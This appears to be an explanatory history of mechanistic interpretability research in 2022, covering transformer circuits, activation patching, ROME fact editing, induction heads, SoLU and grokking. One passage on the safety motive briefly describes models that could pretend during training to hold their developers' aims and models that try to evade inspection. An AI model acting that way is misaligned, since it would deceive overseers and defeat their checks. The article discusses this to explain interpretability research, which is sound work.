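# Mechanistic interpretability in 2022: from induction heads to causal scrubbing

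## The field at the start of 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out, component by component, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture, but an automatic training process sets its weights, adjusting these millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect the weights, but nothing labels what each one does, and researchers often compare the job to recovering source code from a compiled program. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, the aim is a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Other kinds of interpretability have narrower aims. A saliency map, for instance, shows which parts of an input most affect an output but doesn't explain the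 steps in between.

By January 2022, researchers had reverse-engineered parts of one image classifier and some very small language models in detail. The next step was to do the same for a language model with a realistic design, which meant dealing with the full transformer.

### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer is the type of network behind GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors. It takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model puts a high probability on "Paris". GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and splits "Eiffel" into three: "E", "iff" and "el".

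The model first embeds each token by looking up its vector in a table with one entry per vocabulary item and adding a second vector for the token's position in the sequence. In GPT-2 small, these vectors are 768 numbers long. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This lets a late layer use what an early layer wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

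GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of 12 attention heads working in parallel, and heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. They move it forward only, from earlier tokens to later ones. A head does two separate things:

- It settles which positions to read. One matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query, and another turns the stream at each position so far into a key. The dot product of query and key gives a score for each position. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern.
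- It settles what to copy. A third matrix turns the stream at each position into a value, the head averages the values using the attention weights, and a fourth matrix writes the average into the stream at the current position.

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (December 2022) traces the Eiffel Tower sentence through one such head. The query at "in" matches keys that mark the last token of a proper noun. The key at "Tower" does this, so nearly all the attention goes there. The value at "Tower" contains the information "located in Paris", which the head copies to "in". Since the head only copies this fact, something earlier must have put it into the stream at "Tower". On the podcast AXRP, Nanda predicted that early heads gather "E", "iff" and "el" at the "Tower" position, and that neurons there respond to the combination by adding the fact. This mechanism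 was a guess, though experiments from early 2022 gave the general picture some support.

Attention patterns are easy to misread. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to copy must still attend somewhere, often to the first token. A naive reader of the patterns for "The cat sat on the mat" could conclude that "The" matters a great deal. Deep in the network, a position may also hold information that other heads moved there and little about its original token.

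The MLP layers do the rest of the processing, one position at a time. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer maps the stream's 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and maps the result back to 768 numbers. Roughly speaking, MLP layers transform the information that attention heads have moved to each position.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at "in" into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to give probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so if "Paris" leads "Rome" by 2, it is about 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other scores are. Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear (apart from a rescaling step just before it), a researcher can split that lead into the direct contributions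 of individual heads and MLP layers.

### Features, circuits and the vision work of 2020

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Nanda concedes that the term is fuzzy and explains it mostly by example: this part of the image contains a curve, this text is Python code, this token is the last one in "Eiffel Tower". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a more definite account, in which a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the intermediate values a network computes as it runs). Projecting the activations onto that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron.

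Olah's team, then at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Their strongest example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron covering a different orientation. They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Images optimised to excite one of the neurons show curves. When the researchers rotated a natural image that excited one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. The weights also fit this interpretation, since each detector adds up the responses of simpler curve detectors lying at tangents along the arc and subtracts those with the opposite orientation. The team then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it mimicked the original detectors to a significant degree. A badly wrong account is unlikely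 to have produced that result, although the team allowed that some rare stimulus other than a curve might also excite the neurons.

The word "circuit" meant a set of features and the weights that connect them. The curve circuit spans two layers. A larger circuit spans four layers and recognises dog heads. It detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to either direction.

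Olah and colleagues suggested that the same features and circuits form in different networks, but they called their evidence anecdotal. It was mainly a few low-level features, such as curve detectors, that recur across several vision models. They also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, so researchers cannot simply read an algorithm from it. The team suspected that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

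In the language-model work of 2022, "circuit" took on a second meaning. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They note that this is coarser than the 2020 definition. This change helped because a head in GPT-2 small can write to 64 dimensions of the stream at once, and there is no principled way to divide those dimensions into features. A neuron, by contrast, writes along a single direction. Treating the whole head as a node avoids this problem but gives a less detailed explanation. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, a circuit in the newer sense would list the heads and MLP layers that produce "Paris", and the list could be complete without identifying the features that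 pass between them.

### Ablation and activation patching

To find out which components belong on such a list, researchers interfere with the model as it runs. The simpler method is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 at the end of the Eiffel Tower sentence, and removing the output of one late head cuts the lead to 1. In that case, the model was relying on that head for much of its answer. Researchers can remove an output by setting it to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on another text, and the choice can change the result.

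Ablation alone does not show what information the head supplied. It might have been the fact about Paris, or only that a place name should come next, which could also favor "Paris" over "Rome" in this sentence. Activation patching can separate these possibilities. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves an internal value, such as the residual stream at "Tower" halfway through the network. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it would normally complete with "Rome". Partway through this run, the researcher overwrites the stream at the last token of "Colosseum" with the saved vector and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved vector was enough to supply the location.

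graphpatch's *What is activation patching?*, a documentation page for a software library, uses the terms clean and corrupted for the two inputs, and recommends trying many such local changes in a loop. Repeating the Colosseum experiment at every layer and position would give a map of where the information sits as the computation proceeds. The two methods shade into each other, since replacing a head's output with its value on another text is an ablation and a patch at the same time.

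### Transformers with one and two layers

The methods used on InceptionV1 in 2020 did not carry over directly to transformers, because InceptionV1 has nothing like an attention head. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic addressed this by studying smaller transformers, with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" starts with a transformer that has no layers. This model computes UE, where E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. Its prediction can depend only on the current token, so at best it approximates a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

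Now add one attention layer. Call a head's query, key, value and output matrices Q, K, V and O, and its attention pattern A. Because heads only add to the stream, the whole model multiplies out into a sum:

logits = UE t + Σ A (UOVE) t

Here t stands for the tokens of the text and the sum runs over the heads. The first term is the table from the model with no layers. In each of the other terms, A mixes information across positions, while the product in brackets acts on every token separately. That product is also a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, showing how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of the other. A second table, built from E, Q and K, shows how strongly one token attends to another. The logits are a linear function of the tokens when the attention patterns are held fixed.

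The two tables together describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which C becomes more likely when the current token is B and A appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues called these skip-trigrams and read many of them directly from the weights. Most heads copied, raising the probability of the token they attended to. By a measure based on the eigenvalues of the second product, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect, because a matrix can pass it and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy.

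The tables also explained a kind of mistake that would look senseless to someone who saw only the model's outputs. One table links A to B and the other links A to C, and neither covers all three tokens together. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must therefore also promote "in bay" and "at mind".

Whether this counts as full understanding depends on the standard. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no mystery but there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

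In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use its queries, keys or values to read the output of a first-layer head. In the model the team analyzed, the link through the keys mattered most, and it produced induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared earlier in the text. In an ablation test, removing the links through values made little difference to the model's accuracy, which supported leaving them out of the analysis. The team later found a bug in its software. The main mechanism was unchanged, but the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

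The framework explained these small models almost completely, though the explanation was more secure for one-layer models than for two-layer ones. It explained much less about ordinary transformers, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and the team had made little progress in understanding their neurons. The team did report similar attention heads in large models, which was the main reason to think that studying the toy models had been worthwhile.

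### The people and their reasons

Safety researchers wanted to check models by more than their behaviour. A model might behave well in training because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it has learned how training works and is pretending to have them, and its behaviour can look the same in both cases. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, June 2022) sorted the abilities researchers hoped for into eight levels. The circuits work was at the first level, which covers explaining what a particular component does. Higher levels involve finding out whether something, such as an internal process of optimisation, exists anywhere in the model, and the highest levels concern models that actively try to evade inspection. Hubinger thought a solution to alignment would come within reach at the sixth level, where developers could reliably train a model not to think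 in a given way, provided it was not yet deceptive. They could then remove the preconditions of deception before it arose. Work at the first level cannot rule out deception, which could be in a part of the model nobody has explained. Nanda shared the safety motive but also worried, on AXRP, that the same knowledge could help companies build more powerful systems.

Chris Olah, who had come from OpenAI, led the work on the framework at Anthropic. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, developed the view of circuits as subgraphs. David Bau of Northeastern University and his collaborators, including Kevin Meng, studied how language models recall facts. Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2022, worked on the problem of polysemantic neurons. Some of the year's work came from independent researchers, including Nanda, who had left Anthropic and would later join DeepMind. The field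 has grown a good deal since then. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists affiliations with more than a dozen companies, universities and non-profits.

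## February and March: where facts are stored, and how models repeat patterns

The guessed mechanism for the Eiffel Tower sentence requires some component to add "located in Paris" to the stream at the last token of the name. Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for that component in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their February 2022 paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, combined a way of locating facts with a way of changing them.

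### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the method for locating facts, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its internal states.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns and will probably answer wrongly.
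- In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one position and one layer they overwrite the state with its clean version.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows which states matter.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, the stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("le", since GPT-2 splits "Needle" in two), recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. This early site was the new finding. States near the end of the network at the final token also had large effects, which was expected because the answer has to be there by then.

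The team then restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. Next, they restored an early state while holding the MLP outputs at that position to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such pattern, so the early states influence the answer largely through the middle MLP layers.

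From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers read the subject's name and add information about the subject to the stream, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the final token. They drew on 2021 work by Mor Geva and colleagues, which described MLP layers as key-value memories, in which a pattern of neuron activity (the key) retrieves stored information (the value). In 2022 Geva's group added that these layers build up a prediction by promoting concepts in the model's vocabulary.

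### Rewriting a fact

If a middle MLP layer stores facts in this way, changing its weights should change a fact. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) does this by editing a single weight matrix, W, the second matrix of an MLP layer, which maps the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. ROME treats the activations at the subject's last token as a key k and the output Wk as the value stored under it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key for the Space Needle and a new value to store under it.

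The key, k\*, is the average of the activations at "le" when various short random texts precede the name. To find the value, v\*, ROME uses gradient descent to search for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages outputs that would alter how the model completes a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a". ROME then replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

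Here C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, describes which keys the layer usually receives. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the name now retrieves the new value. W′ disturbs the existing associations less, in squared error, than any other matrix with that property. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

To test the edits, the team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each pair a true fact with a false replacement. An edit should make the model prefer the false answer, including when the prompt uses different words, and should leave similar subjects alone. Other landmarks in Seattle should stay there. On GPT-2 XL, the success rates were as follows:

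| Method | Original prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a network that predicts weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine, while it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. But the edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is" does not change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Human raters also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the constrained fine-tuning method.

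ROME edited one fact at a time. In October, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J). MEMIT also minimises the total error over old and new associations, whereas ROME requires each key to retrieve its new value exactly. When applied repeatedly, ROME began to degrade at 32 edits. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% of paraphrases. Its score on similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%.

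### Does the location matter?

ROME's edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. This seemed to confirm causal tracing, but the comparison used averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared edit success with tracing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

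Tracing results barely predicted whether an edit would succeed, although an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a strong trace there if tracing shows where a fact is stored. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest trace outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet ROME's average score for installing the new answer was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

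Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing. In one variant, the edit had to make the model give the true answer when noise was added to the subject. Tracing somewhat predicted editing success in this variant, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The tracing measurements still hold, since restoring those states does recover the answer, and ROME still changes what the model outputs. But the objection weakens the inference between the two, because a successful edit at some layer is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there. A plausible reason is that the residual stream is a sum, so a large enough vector from one layer can outweigh what the others added. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, which already made the exact layer less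 important. Some later users of ROME skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tries to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, uses the default layer from a software library.

### How the edits have held up

Later tests found problems with the edits themselves. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied ROME and MEMIT edits one after another to the same model. The model forgot other facts gradually at first, and eventually broke down. This happened later with MEMIT than with ROME. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that edited models that pass the usual tests can revert to the old fact when the prompt includes certain context.

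Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used a simpler test on nine methods descended from ROME, including MEMIT. They edited a model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" instead of "French", then added "not" to the prompt. After MEMIT edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary CounterFact prompts, but also to 69.4% of negated ones, for which it is wrong. Language models can be poor at negation anyway, so editing may not be the only cause of these errors, and on one of the four datasets the error rate under negation was only 6.2%. A second test gives stronger evidence of a problem with editing. Asked whether the edited statement was true or false, a Qwen2.5 model edited with MEMIT was right 37.3% of the time, although it completed the original prompt with the new answer in 93.4% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude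 that the edits mostly tie a name to an output word. ROME's design makes that plausible, because its search for v\* optimizes almost entirely for the target word.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Believe It or Not* by testing whether a new fact carries over to related contexts. Editing the weights identified as storing a fact did not implant a new one deeply. Fine-tuning on many generated documents consistent with the new fact often did, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

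Research on weight editing continues, but much of it now concerns long sequences of updates, as in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). *LOKI* (2026) still writes new knowledge into the weights and aims to avoid any external memory. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) retrieves the relevant fact for each question and lowers the probability of the old answer, so it does not require knowing where the model stores facts.

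### Induction heads, step by step

Editing concerns facts that a model learned in training, whereas *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how models use the text they are given. Anthropic published the study on 8 March 2022. The same group had already found induction heads in two-layer models, and the study examines how much these heads explain in larger ones.

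Suppose a story has mentioned "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has just reached another "D". Two heads in different layers cooperate to predict "urs":

1. At the first "urs", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one step back and copies information about "D" into the stream. The stream at "urs" now records which token came before it.
2. At the new "D", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its key at the first "urs" draws on the information that the previous-token head left there, so query and key match and the attention goes to "urs".
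3. The induction head copies "urs" from that position and raises its logit as the next token.

Once "urs" appears, the same steps predict "ley". The mechanism needs two layers because a head scores each position using only the information available there and at the current position. Without the earlier head, nothing at "urs" would show that "D" preceded it. (GPT-2 appears to have a second version, in which the earlier head retrieves the position of the previous "D" and the induction head shifts it forward by one.)

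The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so it also works on random sequences that don't appear in the training text. Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. They also hypothesized that these heads match tokens that are similar but not identical, and that this looser matching accounts for most in-context learning in large models.

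### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early on. This is broader than few-shot learning, which is what the term often means, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and their score is the average loss at the 50th token of a text minus the average loss at the 500th. A score of 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

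The team tracked this score through the training of 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, the score rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall training loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed neither the bump nor the jump in the score.

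Predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as the mechanism would suggest. Models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

A coincidence in time could still have some other cause, so the team altered the architecture. In the "smeared key" models, each head learns a number s between 0 and 1 and replaces its key at position j with a mixture:

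new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

The key at "urs" can now include information about "D" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it sooner than before. These results are good evidence that matching on the previous token produces the jump, but they can't show that a large model still relies on the same mechanism at the end of training.

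The ablations gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational for large models. They did not ablate the full-scale models, partly because of the computing required.

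For large models, they offered examples instead. One induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that came next in the other language. Another worked on lines that each fit a pattern, such as a month followed by an animal. At "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier "April fish" and largely passed over "grey bird", which shares a word but has the wrong pattern. These heads make the looser kind of matching plausible, but a few chosen examples can't show how common it is.

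The basic mechanism has replicated well. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention patterns in a two-layer model with idealised ones. The ideal previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the replaced head's contribution to the loss. A simple induction pattern preserved about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points. Redwood returned to this gap in December with a stricter test, causal scrubbing. Earlier that autumn, induction heads were also found in a larger circuit in GPT-2 small. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with high induction scores in all eight small open models it examined. Removing the highest-scoring head in each model clearly impaired copying in three of them, but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did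 at least comparable damage.

### Which heads drive few-shot learning

The claim about large models has held up less well, partly because of the score. A two-layer model scored about the same as one with 13 billion parameters, which should have raised doubts about how well the score measures the ability to learn a task from examples.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) offered a rival explanation. It identified attention heads whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate, such as "give the capital of this country". Combining these outputs into one vector and adding it to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task. Some but not all of these heads were induction heads.

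Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy. But heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so the researchers repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply.

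The results reversed on the 2022 score, the difference between early and late tokens, which induction heads affected more than function-vector heads did in models above about 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues were therefore largely measuring a different ability from the one most readers had in mind, and they had said that their definition was broader than few-shot learning.

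The two kinds of head may still be related. Using the Pythia models' released training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. The researchers suggested that induction might be a step toward the more abstract mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also makes the distinction less clear by describing "symbolic induction heads" whose outputs behave like function vectors.

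Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repetition, about 32% of the total. This model showed no phase change during training, had fewer and weaker induction heads, and was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences.

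The model trained without pressure to copy nevertheless learned few-shot tasks that copying cannot solve, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo", and at about the same point in training. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. Part of the ordinary model's score came from repeating answers that appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed those examples, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the other model 22.1%. These are low accuracies from fairly small models, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind. The abrupt phase change does not seem to be necessary, but because some induction heads survived, the experiment leaves open whether a weaker form of induction still helps the other heads develop.

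## June to September: overlapping features and a fully explained small network

Neither ROME nor the work on induction heads made neurons easier to interpret. ROME can rewrite a fact in an MLP layer without anyone knowing what the layer's neurons respond to, and induction heads are in the attention layers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The Anthropic team found this problem especially severe in language models. Over the summer of 2022, the team first tried to train models without it and then developed a theory of what causes it. In the same months, Nanda and Tom Lieberum reverse-engineered a network small enough to explain almost completely.

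### Neurons as variables

In June 2022, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* extended the comparison with compiled programs to explain why polysemantic neurons are such an obstacle. A network's weights are like the program's instructions, and its activations are like the computer's memory. The instruction y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Likewise, a weight connects two activations and means little until someone knows what they represent. Researchers can't try every possible state of the memory, because the number of states grows exponentially with its size. Programmers split memory into variables that can be understood separately, and Olah argued that interpretability has to do the same with activations.

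Neurons are the natural candidates for variables. The activation function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons but does not guarantee it. Olah calls a set of axes that is special in this way a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating its axes and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it would give the same model.

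### SoLU

On the same day, Anthropic published an attempt to strengthen that encouragement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of inputs to the layer's neurons, and the multiplication is entry by entry. Large entries suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature represented by one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost intact, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

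SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. To test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, evaluators from the team looked at about 20 snippets of text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

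Some of the newly readable neurons suggested that early and late layers have different roles. Early neurons often join tokens into words. One, for example, responds to "ing" after "Trend". Late neurons often turn words back into tokens. One responds to "st" by raising the logit of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers".

The added LayerNorm is also the method's weak point. Its output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, so it can restore a spread-out feature that SoLU has shrunk. One member of the team sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations. They later became more pessimistic about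 their measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it responds strongly and several when it responds weakly.

Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the LayerNorm made it possible again. This is some evidence that polysemanticity arises because models benefit from representing more features than they have neurons, though the team called the evidence circumstantial.

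### Grokking

Nanda and Lieberum's small network showed a puzzling delay in learning that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Grokking*. They had trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations after seeing only some of the entries. One task was division mod 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching 97. Trained on half the table, the model got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to become equally accurate.

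Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking. It typically occurred when the training set was close to the minimum size the model needed to generalise. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training, more than halved the data needed compared with most other adjustments they tried.

In August, Nanda and Lieberum published an explanation of a network that had grokked addition mod 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account the following January. The network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It receives two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and produces a logit for each answer c from 0 to 112. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but generalised to the rest only after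 about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

### Adding on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds them by adding angles. It does this at five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so adding 1 moves k/113 of a full turn. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
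2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
   sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
3. For each candidate c, the output weights compute
   cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc
   and add up the results for the five frequencies to give the logit.

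For any given c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers, so the third step is a weighted sum. The wrapping needs no separate step because a full turn leads back to the start.

For example, 50 + 90 is 140, which wraps around to 27. At frequency 14, the number 50 is 22/113 of a turn from zero and 90 is 17/113. These add up to 39/113, which is the position of 27. All five cosines equal 1 at c = 27, so with equal weights they sum to 5. At c = 28 they sum to about −1.97.

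A single frequency would leave very little margin. At frequency 14, the numbers 19 and 35 lie beside 27 on the circle, and each has a cosine of 0.998. Adding the cosines from the other four frequencies brings each number's total to only about 1.4 out of a possible 5.

Several tests support this account. When Nanda and colleagues fitted one weight to each of the five cosines, the formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. Replacing the real logits with the formula's output lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. When the team removed ten directions from the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, the network did worse than random guessing.

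The account is less complete for individual neurons. A simple formula at a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and less for the other 79.

### How the network came to generalise

Knowing the algorithm allowed the team to look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures. Restricted loss shows how well the network does when its logits keep only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss shows how well it does on the training data without them. Together these divided training into three phases:

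- Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400. The training loss falls, but the network isn't yet using the key frequencies.
- Circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss stay flat while excluded loss rises, so the network increasingly relies on the key frequencies even for pairs it has memorised.
- Cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removes the memorised solution, which needs larger weights, and the test loss suddenly drops.

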